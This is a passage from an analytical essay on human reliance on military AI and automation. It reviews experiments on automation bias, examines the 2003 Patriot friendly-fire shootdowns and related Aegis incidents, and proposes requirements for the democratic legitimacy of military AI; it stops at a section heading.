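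Participants still had some sense of when they were wrong. If their first answers were as accurate in the rounds with disagreement as in the rest, the published rates imply that they gave up about 53 percent of their right answers and about 72 percent of their wrong ones. People who changed their minds had also been less confident initially, with an average rating of 49 on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with 66 for those who did not.

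The robot's physical presence made no difference to these decisions. A second experiment, which had 423 participants according to the Houston Herald, compared virtual robots that varied in how human they looked. People trusted the most humanlike robot modestly more than the least humanlike one.

Holbrook and colleagues describe the behaviour as overtrust, which it was relative to the robot's real accuracy. But participants couldn't discover that accuracy, because they never learned whether an answer was right, and the robot said that it could process images but could make mistakes. Someone who is right 72 percent of the time and believes the robot is right 80 percent of the time should defer to it whenever the two disagree. It is worrying that people were ready to assume the robot was so accurate on so little evidence. Those who rated the robot as more intelligent deferred more often, although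 it had done nothing to justify the rating. The experiments compared robots only with other robots, so they don't show whether a confident human stranger would have had the same influence.

Australian trainee officers behaved very differently when they could keep watching the person they might shoot. For *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues tested 81 trainees at the Australian Defence Force Academy in August and September 2024. Each trainee watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds while controlling the sights of a remote gun that protected soldiers on a reconnaissance mission. In each clip, a stranger appeared near the soldiers. The trainees were allowed to fire only if they had positively identified hostile intent.

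Some clips showed boxes and correct labels like those of object-recognition software, some showed boxes and wrong labels, and others had none. Neither the presence of labels nor their accuracy had a statistically significant effect on whether trainees made the right decision. Dobos and colleagues suggest that the trainees trusted their own eyes. The researchers had also warned the trainees that labels could be wrong, which may have led some to ignore the labels entirely.

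With so few participants, the analysis could have missed a moderate effect of the labels. Even the most precise estimates are consistent with correct labels raising the odds of a right decision by about half, or cutting them by a third, relative to the average clip.

In one set of clips, the stranger carried either a rifle or a camera. The published estimates imply that, in the sharper footage, trainees decided correctly about 93 percent of the time when the object was a rifle but only about 29 percent of the time when it was a camera. They usually shot the person with the camera, and correct labels did not detectably stop them. However, the labels were wrong as often as they were right, and a system that is wrong half the time deserves little attention. The trainees' indifference to the labels may therefore have been good calibration, even though their own judgment was poor.

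By far the largest military sample is in *Black Box Warfare* (Shandler, Gross and Shereshevsky, 2026), which reports two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The experiments recreated the interface and functions of a real targeting system. Participants considered simulated strikes. The intelligence came from human analysts in some cases and from AI in others, according to the project description in the University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*.

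Participants were more willing to approve a strike based on input from human intelligence officers than on input from the system. The gap was widest when the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information. A reader's comment on *AI for Military Support* (2026), a Schneier on Security blog post about the study, describes the extra detail as three pieces of source data for each strike. Shereshevsky reports that the team found no evidence of automation bias, but he calls the work a single study with clear limitations.

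*Black Box Warfare* describes the gap as algorithm aversion, which is correct only if the system deserved as much trust as the analysts. Suppose an officer believes that analysts are right about 92 percent of targets and the system about 85 percent. If a wrongful strike is four times as bad as letting a real target go, the officer needs 80 percent confidence to approve a strike, and so approves on either source. If the expected harm to civilians makes a wrongful strike nine times as bad, the officer needs 90 percent confidence and approves only on the analysts' word. The gap has widened even though the officer's opinion of the system hasn't changed. If that opinion is accurate, the officer is relying on each source to the right degree.

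The effect of the extra detail is also ambiguous. The abstract of *Black Box Warfare* describes more thoughtful evaluation of the system's recommendations, and officers who can see the underlying intelligence may well judge it on its merits. But detail can also make a bad recommendation more persuasive. Researchers could test which happened by attaching the same amount of detail to plainly mistaken targets and counting how many officers rejected them.

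### Why the results differ

The studies differ in too many ways for any comparison between them to isolate a single cause, but some explanations fit the evidence better than others.

| Study | Participants | Could they check the advice? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horowitz and Kahn | 9,000 adults in nine countries | Yes in easier rounds, often not in harder ones | Switched most often if they had a modest background in AI |
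| Kahn and colleagues | 236 cadets and 702 young members of the public | Yes, in the rounds analysed | Cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often |
| Holbrook and colleagues | 135 and 423 people in two experiments | No | Gave way to most of the robot's random disagreements |
| Dobos and colleagues | 81 Australian trainee officers | Yes, by watching the video | Labels had no detectable effect |
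| *Black Box Warfare* | 2,015 Israeli military personnel | More easily with the added detail | Approved fewer strikes on the system's intelligence until they received more detail |

The ability to check advice is the most promising explanation. Deference was strongest in the drone experiments, where the evidence disappeared from the screen before the robot gave its opinion, and undetectable in the Australian experiment, where the stranger stayed in view. Some support also comes from within a single study, in which Horowitz and Kahn found that people switched three to four percentage points more often in the harder rounds. Lyell and Coiera's review of mostly civilian experiments likewise linked automation bias to answers that are complicated to verify.

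High stakes do not always make people resist AI. The drone experiments by Holbrook and colleagues and the Israeli experiments both described lives at risk, but only the Israeli participants were wary. The direction of the advice may matter more. The Israeli experiments concerned approval for strikes, so a participant who distrusted the system could simply decline to attack. In the drone experiments, the robot advised sparing people in some cases and killing them in others, and participants who had first identified civilians were less likely to change their minds than those who had first identified enemies. People in both studies may be more resistant to an AI that urges them to kill than to one that urges restraint. That would be sensible if killing the wrong person is a worse error than sparing an enemy. An experiment could test this by having the Israeli replica system advise against some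 strikes that human analysts supported.

Participants in both the drone and the Australian experiments were warned that the AI could be wrong, but only the Australians seemed to act on the warning, so this does not explain the difference. Time pressure explains little either. Participants in the drone task saw the pictures only briefly but had unlimited time to answer, and they still deferred to the AI. Horowitz and Kahn imposed time limits, but their measure of difficulty combined the time available with how much of the aircraft was visible, so it cannot separate the effects of the two.

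Cadets and civilians responded differently to the same aircraft task, so the kind of person who takes part clearly matters. Soldiers can still show automation bias, though. The cadets followed about one in twelve pieces of wrong advice when they could have checked it, and no one has tested them on the drone task, in which participants could not check the advice.

The two teams disagree partly because they made different comparisons. Holbrook and colleagues measured reliance against the adviser's actual accuracy, while the Israeli team compared reliance on AI with reliance on people. Officers can prefer human advice and still show automation bias, so both results could occur in the same group. For example, if 60 of 100 proposed targets were valid, officers might approve 80 when analysts proposed them and 70 when the system did. They would trust the system less than they trusted analysts, but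 would still approve at least ten of its targets that they should have refused.

### What the experiments have not tested

In the aircraft, drone and Australian experiments, the AI was wrong about half the time. Frequent errors give researchers more chances to see how people respond, but an army would be unlikely to keep a system that performed so badly. The errors that matter in service may be the rare ones made by a system that is nearly always right. Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research in which people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. Participants who see only ten or twelve cases have no time to become complacent.

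None of the five studies followed operators through months of routine use. The cadets finished their survey in a median of 12 minutes. An analyst who has checked a system's labels daily for months and found almost no mistakes may trust it more than a cadet who has just started using it, but might also have learned its weak points. To see which effect is stronger, researchers would have to follow the same people over time and insert occasional errors in cases where the researchers already knew the correct answer.

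The experiments also provide little evidence about failures to act when a system raises no alarm. Kahn and colleagues note that their design could not detect these errors of omission, because participants could revise an answer only after receiving advice. In the other studies too, the researchers showed participants each target or person and asked for a decision. By contrast, if software draws boxes around nine launchers and misses a tenth, an analyst searching a large area has to notice the tenth without being prompted.

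The studies also do not measure what happens when a system greatly increases the number of decisions. As an illustration, Shereshevsky compares human staff who find 100 legitimate targets in a year with an AI system that produces 50 a day. At that rate the system would propose 18,250 targets a year. Officers who approved only one in ten would still authorise 1,825 strikes, compared with at most 100 if they relied on the human staff. They would also have less time to review each target, a concern that press reports about Israel's Lavender targeting system have raised. An experiment that presents a dozen cases cannot show whether officers would stay cautious under such a workload.

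The participants were mostly civilians or officers in training. Kahn and colleagues recommend similar experiments with sergeants and other non-commissioned officers, other branches of the armed forces, and mid- and late-career officers. Experience might make these groups more alert to a system's mistakes, or it might strengthen their habit of relying on it.

Every participant was also free to disagree with the machine. In a real unit, procedures may tell operators to accept a system's output unless they have a strong reason to reject it, and a commander may want to know why they rejected it. Kahn and colleagues point out that procedures that require more trust than a system's accuracy warrants can lead to bad decisions even when no individual operator is biased. They suggest studying this with teams in a laboratory. Until someone does so, the evidence has to come from accidents involving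 real crews, such as the Patriot shootdowns of 2003.

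## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, US Army Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. Between the two losses, an American F-16 pilot fired on a Patriot radar that had locked on to the plane. Patriot's computers applied criteria that engineers had programmed, whereas newer AI systems learn from data. But like an analyst looking at a labelled box in Maven, Patriot crews had to decide whether to believe a machine's label, and they had very little time.

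### How Patriot works

A Patriot battery's radar tracks objects in the air, and a computer classifies each one, for example as an aircraft or a ballistic missile. The computer uses the object's position, speed and flight path, along with any reply to an electronic query called identification friend or foe (IFF). It displays the result as a symbol to two soldiers in a cabin on a truck, who can call up more data about the object, such as its speed. A battalion command post supervises several batteries.

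In an IFF exchange, the battery sends a signal and a transponder on a friendly aircraft answers with a code. Coalition aircraft in Iraq used an unencrypted code, Mode 1, and there was also an encrypted one, Mode 4. A correct reply is strong evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but no reply is much weaker evidence that it is hostile, because a friendly aircraft's transponder may be broken.

Patriot has two engagement modes. In semi-automatic mode, it fires only if an operator authorises the shot, so a human is in the loop. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, so a human is on the loop. The crew can also abort a missile in flight.

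Hawley (2017) recounts in *Patriot Wars* that engineers adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s American system for destroying nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft fly and misclassification is much more likely. Hawley, a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, had studied Patriot since the late 1970s, and his early work supported the view that automatic mode was unsuitable against aircraft. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews in its guidance not to use automatic mode.

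In the 1991 Gulf War, Patriot crews switched to automatic mode to engage Iraq's Scud missiles, because ballistic missiles leave too little time for a person to handle every step. By 2002, automatic mode was the default in Army guidance, according to Kahn and colleagues, whose study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) compares Patriot with the Navy's Aegis system.

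### The Tornado

At 2:48 a.m. local time on March 23, 2003, Tornado ZG710 was returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises what a Royal Air Force (RAF) board of inquiry learned from the flight recorder, the wreckage, and British and American witnesses.

As the Tornado began its descent, its flight path met the Patriot computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar signals. The Patriot crew's screen showed one coming straight at them. The battery sent an IFF query and received no reply. The crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. They fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed, and their missile killed both British airmen instantly.

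Other accounts give different times. Hawley put the decision at under ten seconds in a 2007 report, while The Cove, an Australian Army website, gives three minutes from the classification to the Tornado's destruction. The three minutes would include the missile's flight, but the gap between Hawley's ten seconds and the RAF board's minute is harder to explain. The board had the recorder and the witness statements, so its figure is probably the best.

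The system misclassified the Tornado because engineers had based its criteria on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, which made them very broad. The board thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have. It also found that the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited, because the plane's flight path was changing. But waiting would have been dangerous if the missile had been real, and the crew had learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

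Identification friend or foe (IFF) failed on both sides. The Tornado's IFF equipment had a fault, most likely a power loss that triggered no cockpit warning. Ground staff had checked Mode 4 before the engines started and found it working, but the board found no firm evidence that the aircraft answered any query during the mission. The Patriot battery could send Mode 4 queries but had no Mode 1 codes loaded. The board counted the missing codes as a contributory factor, although they would have helped only if the Tornado could still reply in Mode 1.

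The battery's main communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach their battalion only through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery. They also could not see the wider airspace. They therefore had little to check the label against, like the participants in the drone experiments whose evidence vanished from the screen. The board listed eight contributory factors, including the route, which planners had drawn up without allowing for the position of the Patriot batteries, and misleading instructions to aircrew about flying without IFF.

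### The F-16 and the F/A-18

On March 24, an American F-16 pilot flying south of Najaf fired an anti-radiation missile at a Patriot battery's radar that had locked on to the plane. The missile damaged the radar but hurt nobody, according to Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery*. The battery's crew had left the system on automatic while they took cover, and it had misidentified the F-16 as hostile, according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). The pilot may not have known that the radar was a Patriot's. The day before, a Patriot crew had fired at what it mistook for an anti-radiation missile.

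Commanders now wanted a second look before any launch. Hawley writes that units left the system in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so nothing could fire until someone returned a launcher to ready.

Shortly after midnight on April 2, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying his F/A-18 back to the carrier *Kitty Hawk* from a mission near Karbala. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) gives US Central Command's account of what followed:

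1. A Patriot battery mistook the plane for an Iraqi missile and notified the battalion command post, which designated its path a missile track.
2. Seconds later, a second battery nearer the front also detected a missile and concluded that it was the target.
3. The matching reports made operators at both batteries and the command post "increasingly confident" that the threat was real.
4. The command post ordered the launch of two missiles.

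Hawley's account of the last step differs from Central Command's, in which people wrongly decided to shoot. In Hawley's account, no one at the command post had yet decided to shoot when the tactical director there gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so readying a launcher removed the last barrier to firing. The director either did not know this or forgot it.

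The two accounts also differ on what the radar had detected. Central Command said that operators had mistaken the plane itself for a missile. According to Hawley, electromagnetic interference had created a false track where there was nothing in the sky. The interceptor was a new type, the PAC-3, which switches on its own seeker as it nears the expected target. The seeker found White's plane instead of a missile.

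Postol sketched how two similar radars tracking the same object could create such a "ghost" in *An Informed Guess About Why Patriot Fired Upon Friendly Aircraft*. If he was right, the agreement between the batteries was weak evidence of a real missile. Suppose each of two radars shows a false missile for one friendly aircraft in 1,000. If their errors are independent, both will do so for only one aircraft in a million, so a second report is strong confirmation. But if the radars cause each other's errors, both may be wrong about the same one in 1,000, and the second report adds no evidence.

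Riggs (2004) reported in *Blue On Blue* that pressing a single tab would have shown the soldiers whether the target was moving as fast as a missile or as slowly as an aircraft. Riggs, a television reporter who had been embedded with the battalion, relied on unnamed Army sources for the events of that night. They said that the screen showed the battery's own position as the missile's predicted impact point, and that the interceptors launched before anyone could look at the data.

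About 100 miles to the south, another battery saw the symbol for White's lead aircraft change to a missile symbol. Its officers had orders to launch, but they had more time because they were further from the front. They examined the flight data and held their fire. Riggs added that none of the battalion's data recorders was working, which made an accurate reconstruction nearly impossible.

### Why most alarms can be false

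Friendly aircraft far outnumbered enemy missiles in this war, so even a very accurate system could have produced mostly false alarms. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US defence secretary, counted about 41,000 coalition sorties and nine engagements of Iraqi ballistic missiles, a ratio it gave as 4,000 to 1.

The table uses invented error rates to show what would happen if the system detected all nine missiles and also mistook a small share of friendly sorties for missiles.

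| Friendly sorties mistaken for missiles | False alarms | Real missiles | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 410 | 9 | 2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 41 | 9 | 18% |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 4 | 9 | 69% |

Even if the system mistook only one in 1,000 friendly flights for a missile, more than four in five of its missile alarms would be false. Most alarms would be for real missiles only if the error rate fell below about one in 4,600. The required rate may be lower still, because several batteries could observe the same flight. The Defense Science Board put the number of possible observations in the millions, and even one error per 100,000 observations would produce ten false alarms per million.

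Patriot's rate of false alarms is not public. Riggs wrote of hundreds of false missile tracks during the war. If there were 200, only about 4 percent of the missile tracks on Patriot screens were real. The computers usually corrected such mistakes on their own, according to CBS News' *The Patriot Flawed?*, and crews caught others. The tracks that US units fired on were much more likely to be real missiles. Nine of the units' 11 engagements were against missiles, and the other two were against friendly aircraft.

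A crew can be right to fire even when most alarms are false. Under the decision rule for calibrated reliance, if an alarm has an 18 percent chance of being real, the crew should fire when letting a missile through would be more than about four and a half times as bad as shooting down a friendly aircraft. A chemical warhead falling on a camp of several thousand soldiers could easily be that bad. But the rule assumes that the crew can't get more information before deciding. Checking the target's speed might have shown within seconds whether the alarm was real, and such a check is very valuable when most alarms are false.

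The Defense Science Board said Patriot's largely automatic procedures would be needed in heavy missile attacks. If an enemy fired 900 missiles amid the same air traffic, an error rate of one in 1,000 would still produce 41 false alarms, but 96 percent of all alarms would be real, so crews would usually be right to trust the system. How much they should rely on it therefore depends on the kind of war as well as the machine, and the Army had trained its crews for a different kind of war from the one they fought in 2003.

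### Hawley's diagnosis

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre at Fort Bliss, asked how crews could stay vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley and his team at the Army Research Laboratory read the inquiry documents, interviewed staff and watched crews train. In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, Hawley (2007) traces the shootdowns to decisions others had made years before.

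The earliest cause was what he calls undisciplined automation, which is close to what Parasuraman and Riley called abuse. Patriot's developers paid little attention to which tasks the automation left to the crew, or to whether the crew could do them. Tests had shown that Patriot misclassified tracks, but developers did not fully fix the fault, and training did not cover it.

Patriot's apparent success against Scuds in 1991 encouraged an Army culture of "trusting the system without question". But that success was doubtful. Joseph Cirincione, who led a congressional investigation, told CBS News that the best evidence supported only two to four interceptions in 44 attempts.

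Training was the third problem. Crews rehearsed fixed drills, and the Army often put inexperienced soldiers in key positions. Hawley quotes the Army's own board of inquiry, which called Patriot "too lethal" for crews with so little training.

Finally, the crews' job was to supervise automation, which people do badly. Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2006), in *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems*, describe a "Catch-22" in this job. An organisation automates a task because it thinks a computer can do it better than a person, and then relies on a person to notice when the computer is wrong. That person has little to do for long periods, loses practice and must then take over suddenly. Hawley concluded that an automated system with a badly trained crew is in effect fully automatic, whatever mode it is in.

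Other inquiries support much of this. The RAF board and the Defense Science Board both reported that the Army trained crews to trust the system. The dangers were also known before the war. A 1996 Pentagon report found "very high 'fratricide' levels" in tests in the early 1990s, according to CBS News, and in one later exercise a Patriot unit with simulated missiles would have shot down four F-16s. Hawley had warned of the risks of automation in air defence in a 1992 paper, so he cannot have devised the argument to fit the accidents, though the paper also gave him a reason to see them as confirmation.

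Hawley's claim that the crews showed automation bias is less well supported. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado saw a missile symbol and got no reply to its IFF query. It had no wider air picture and no figures for how often the system was wrong. The crew relied on Patriot too much, but had little means of knowing that. In Hawley's own account of the F/A-18 shootdown, the director was trying to prepare for a shot without yet taking it, and the order's effect was misunderstood, which is a failure of training and design more than an excess of trust.

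Not every soldier trusted the system. Riggs described crews who had seen false missiles for weeks and were struggling to tell them from real ones. The day after White's death, 15 missiles appeared at once on the screen of the battery that had shot him down. The crew lost contact with the command post and did not fire, although it had the authority to.

### Faulty equipment and poor communications

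A simpler explanation is that the equipment failed. The RAF board found that a Mode 4 reply from the Tornado would have prevented both the classification and the launch. The Defense Science Board listed Mode 4's very poor performance first among the three shortfalls it identified, and was puzzled that nobody had fixed a fault that exercises had revealed many times. According to an Army briefing described by Government Executive, one reason for the fault was that aircraft in earlier tests received so many queries that their transponders became overloaded.

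The second shortfall the Defense Science Board identified was poor communication. Patriot, Navy ships and airborne radar planes could not reliably share and match their tracks, so a battery could be "very much alone". A Patriot unit in Jordan had seen false missiles before the invasion, but according to an Army document quoted by Riggs, units supporting the Marines in Kuwait never received the information.

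Asking which changes would have saved each aircraft is one way to compare these explanations with Hawley's, though the answers are partly conjecture, especially for the F/A-18.

| Change | Tornado | F/A-18 |
|---|---|---|
| A working IFF reply | Yes, according to the RAF board | Not if the track was false; perhaps if the radar was following the plane |
| Better communications | Probably, by showing the crew the wider air picture | Links between Patriot units spread the mistake; outside radar might have exposed it |
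| Narrower criteria for missiles | Probably, if the Tornado's descent no longer met them | Unknown |
| A crew trained to check or wait | Probably, because the computer would have reclassified the track | Probably, since another battery checked its data and held fire |

Faulty IFF explains the Tornado's loss well but may have nothing to do with the F/A-18's. Poor communications also explain the Tornado's loss better than the F/A-18's. Weak training and badly designed automation bear on both, which favours Hawley's diagnosis. But the explanations are compatible. Transponders will always fail sometimes, and a battery that treats a missing reply as a sign of a missile can turn such a failure into a launch. Better checks by the crew would make these failures less dangerous, and more reliable transponders would reduce the number of dangerous choices the crew has to make. *Machine Failing* (2024)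 points to earlier flaws in how the Army acquired the software.

Later test results are consistent with both views. In a 2006 trial of software meant to correct the problems of 2003, Hawley's team again saw crews shoot down simulated friendly aircraft. The team also saw dropped tracks and lost network connections, so the trial did not separate human errors from technical ones.

After White's death, the Air Force first went to the opposite extreme and barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley judged that this in effect took Patriot out of the war, because a ballistic missile could land before permission came. Iraq had stopped firing ballistic missiles by then.

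Later changes gave crews more control. Hawley's 2011 article in Armed Forces Journal, *Not by widgets alone*, describes a feature called Weapon Safe, which requires an operator's explicit consent to an engagement. Instructors also began to include incidents like those of 2003 in training and to teach crews how to question a classification. The Defense Science Board had called for more operator involvement, and Hawley agreed with that aim. By 2017, however, he doubted that people could reliably supervise such a system, and he noted that the Army had not substantially lengthened its training. If he is right, requiring consent will help only crews with the skill and time to refuse it.

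### What the public learned, and when

Officials admitted the Tornado's loss at once but took more than a year to explain it.

- **March 23, 2003:** British Defence Secretary Geoff Hoon promised "urgent reviews" of missile batteries and aircraft procedures, as PBS (2003) reported.
- **April 2003:** Central Command said that a Patriot had probably shot down the F/A-18, according to CBS News.
- **May 14, 2004:** The British government published the RAF board's findings in summary. Caplin (2004), a defence minister, told Parliament that no single cause was to blame. Central Command announced its own conclusion that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and found no negligence, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).
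- **December 10, 2004:** Central Command released a summary on the F/A-18, more than 20 months after White's death.
- **January 2005:** The Defense Science Board issued its public summary. The full report remained classified.

The British summary was the most informative official account of any single incident. It named eight contributory factors, including failings by both British and American forces. Central Command's summary of the F/A-18 shootdown did not explain how operators had mistaken the plane for a much faster missile. A spokeswoman said the release was delayed because the head of Central Command had asked for a review of the findings, but she did not know what the review had concluded.

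On the same day, the U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004) reported that Patriot had intercepted all nine missiles it engaged, and acknowledged the three friendly-fire incidents further down. The claim was accurate, and so was Hawley's figure that 18 percent of US Patriot engagements had hit friendly aircraft. A citizen judging the system would need both figures, because the Army's covers the missiles that Patriot tried to stop, while Hawley's covers everything that US crews engaged.

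Accounts of responsibility also differ. Central Command told the Washington Post that no disciplinary action was warranted. Hawley later revealed that an Army board had recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not aborting the missile in flight. He considered this unfair because the crews had done what they were trained to do. White's father, a former Air Force pilot, did not hold the soldiers responsible either. According to Riggs, he complained that the Army had not warned aircrews that Patriot radars were showing friendly planes as missiles.

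### Aegis and the USS Vincennes

The Navy's Aegis system has automation much like Patriot's. According to Kahn and colleagues, Aegis can alert sailors to a threat and leave them to engage it, or it can fire by itself unless someone intervenes. The two systems differ mainly in training and authority.

| | Patriot in 2003 | Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| Who identifies a target | The computer, with two soldiers in the battery's cabin and a battalion command post | Several qualified sailors, who can identify tracks by hand even when the system is in an autonomous mode |
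| What training emphasised | Fast reaction, fixed drills and trust in the system | Human responsibility and the possibility of faulty equipment |
| Whose judgment the organisation favoured | The machine's | The human's |

The contrast has limits, because a crew following a 1991 Navy training manual could also have shot down the Tornado. The manual, which Kahn and colleagues quote, warned that IFF equipment might be malfunctioning and told sailors to get as many air units as possible on an unidentified contact. But if time was short and no correct reply came, it said, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy".

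The Navy's approach had already failed badly in the *Vincennes* shootdown of 1988. Aegis showed the Iranian airliner climbing, but the crew reported a descending military aircraft. They were fighting Iranian ships at the time and had intelligence warnings of an attack that weekend. A year earlier, an Iraqi jet had struck another American ship, the USS *Stark*. The *Vincennes* crew were expecting an attack, and this seems to have led them to misread what Aegis showed.

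The crew overrode an output that favoured holding fire, even though the evidence on their own displays supported that output. Under calibrated reliance, they needed very strong evidence to override it, because a mistake could kill everyone aboard an airliner. Simply giving people more authority over Patriot would therefore replace some errors with others.

It is hard to say which service's approach is safer overall. The *Vincennes* killed 290 people and the Patriot batteries three, but that difference reflects the number of people aboard the aircraft more than doctrine. A fair comparison would require knowing how often each system tracked friendly or civilian aircraft and how often crews or computers caught a mistake. The Army moved towards the Navy's model. In the 2006 trial it tested a larger fire-coordination centre, similar in concept to the combat information centre of an Aegis cruiser,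 because it no longer considered a two-person crew in a van enough.

### Friendly fire in 2024 and 2026

In December 2024 the Aegis cruiser USS *Gettysburg*, which was accompanying the carrier *Harry S. Truman* in the Red Sea, fired two missiles at the carrier's F/A-18s. One destroyed an aircraft, whose crew ejected, and the other missed. The ship targeted a third F/A-18 but did not fire. According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos*, Navy investigators called the incident entirely avoidable and blamed established patterns of miscommunication and oversight. They found that the captain had "low situational awareness" and that the team in the ship's combat information centre could not help him regain it.

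Failing technology contributed to the misidentification. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* describes frequent losses of the data link that shared aircraft positions across the carrier group. IFF displays showed old information, omitted some replies and failed to match others to the right tracks. Sailors on watch did not clearly understand which identification functions were working.

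Automation therefore played a part, but a different one than in 2003. The reported findings concern people who formed a wrong picture of the battle from unreliable displays, rather than an unintended launch. To rely on their equipment to the right degree, the sailors needed to know which parts had failed that night. Lee and See would call this a problem of temporal specificity, since trust has to match a system's condition at the moment of use.

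On March 2, 2026, early in the war with Iran, Kuwaiti air defences shot down three American F-15Es. All six crew members ejected safely. Central Command said the mistake happened during combat that included attacks by Iranian aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones (Al-Monitor, 2026). Kuwait acknowledged responsibility, but neither government immediately explained the error.

Early reports disagreed even about which weapon shot down the three F-15Es. New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI Systems* described a general consensus that a Kuwaiti Patriot was responsible, but it also cited anonymous sources in the Wall Street Journal who blamed a Kuwaiti F/A-18. Patriot's automation was not the cause if a fighter shot them down. If a Patriot battery did, investigators would need to establish which mode it was in, whether the planes answered its IFF queries,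 and what the crew could check before launch.

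## What democratic legitimacy requires of military AI

Democratic legitimacy, the citizens' standard for trusting military AI, is easy to confuse with legality, effectiveness or popularity.

Legality depends on whether the law permits a weapon and the way forces use it. Much of that law is international humanitarian law, which protects civilians, limits how armies fight, and binds dictatorships and democracies alike. A dictator whose forces obeyed every rule would still lack democratic legitimacy, so obedience alone cannot confer it.

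Effectiveness means success at a military task. Patriot was effective against missiles in 2003, but it also endangered friendly aircraft. Whether that danger was acceptable was a separate question, for the public's representatives as well as the Army to decide.

Popularity is not enough to make a system democratically legitimate, because people may have been misled about it or may approve of one that nobody has authorised. Approval can also differ from perceived legitimacy. In *AI, Trust, Culture, and the Military (Part 2)*, a US Army War College podcast, Lushenko, Sparrow and Henschke discuss a survey of Army chaplains about drone strikes. The chaplains sometimes considered a strike legitimate but supported it less. Their views of a strike's legality and its morality could also differ widely, especially depending on where it took place.

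### Input, process and results

The German political scientist Fritz Scharpf, writing about the European Union, distinguished two sources of legitimacy. Input legitimacy comes from government by the people, in which decisions follow what citizens want, and output legitimacy from government for the people, in which decisions solve citizens' problems. In 2013 Vivien Schmidt added throughput legitimacy, which depends on how competent, open and accountable the process between input and output is, and whether officials consult the people affected.

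| Source of legitimacy | Question about a military AI system | Where to look for an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Did citizens' representatives choose to have it? | Votes on laws and budgets |
| Throughput | Do the people who run it follow fair and open procedures? | Inspections, decision records, inquiries |
| Output | Does it protect citizens at a cost they accept? | Attacks stopped, lives saved and lost |

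Schmidt argues that input and output can partly make up for each other. An independent central bank, for example, gives voters little say but can earn acceptance by keeping prices stable. Throughput differs in that careful procedure will not make a policy legitimate if nobody wanted it and it fails, but a corrupt or secretive process can discredit one that is popular and successful.

Defenders of military AI usually justify it by its results, such as soldiers' lives saved. Citizens can judge economic policy partly by the inflation they notice when shopping, but they cannot count the correct strikes a targeting program helped to make in another country, so they depend on reports from the people who run it. Good results therefore do little for the program's legitimacy unless someone independent can check them.

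The British philosopher Onora O'Neill reached a similar conclusion about trust. In her 2002 BBC Reith Lectures and a 2013 talk, she argued that a society should want well-placed trust, not simply more trust. That means trusting the trustworthy and distrusting the untrustworthy, which requires evidence of whether a person or institution is competent, honest and reliable in the relevant matter. Well-placed trust is the citizen's counterpart to calibrated reliance. If a ministry's publicity raised the share of the public who trusted an unsafe targeting system from 40 to 60 percent, it would have misled another fifth of the public.

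O'Neill also doubts that publishing more information is enough, because people may be unable to assess it and publication does not prevent deception. She recommends that institutions make themselves vulnerable to the people whose trust they want. Her example is a shop that takes back socks without asking questions. A defence ministry could do something similar by letting an outside inspector suspend a system.

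### Six requirements for a defence system

These theories suggest six requirements. Authorisation and the power to withdraw a system give citizens input. Limits, oversight and a person who answers for harm make the process fair. Disclosure of failures lets citizens judge the results and decide how much to trust the institution. The table applies the requirements to an invented program that ranks targets.

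| Requirement | What would meet it | What would fall short |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful authorisation | Legislators vote for the program knowing that it ranks targets | The money comes from a general budget for "digital services" |
| Stated limits | Published rules list the permitted kinds of target and the decisions reserved for people | A promise of responsible use |
| Independent oversight | An inspector outside the chain of command can read the program's logs | The office that bought the program reviews it |
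| Disclosure of failures | The ministry explains each serious error by a fixed deadline | An inquiry with no end date |
| Someone who answers for harm | A named official must explain a wrongful strike and can face sanctions | The ministry blames "the system" |
| Power to withdraw | The legislature can stop the program, and staff can work without it | The contract or the loss of older skills makes stopping impractical |

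Official limits are often vague. *Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI* (Patel, 2025) gives the example of a 2023 Pentagon directive on autonomy in weapons, under which anyone who commands or operates a weapon must apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when using force. The directive gives no guidance on what is appropriate or who decides. This makes it hard for an inspector to find anyone in breach of the rule.

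Whoever answers for harm must be human. Sparrow, a philosopher, points out on the War College podcast that a computer cannot be tried for war crimes or explain a soldier's death to a grieving relative.

The requirements should be stricter when a system could do more harm. Ordinary budget approval is enough for software that schedules lorry repairs, while software that ranks people for attack should meet all six. None of the six requires a referendum, a vote on each strike or the publication of computer code.

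### The House of Lords inquiry

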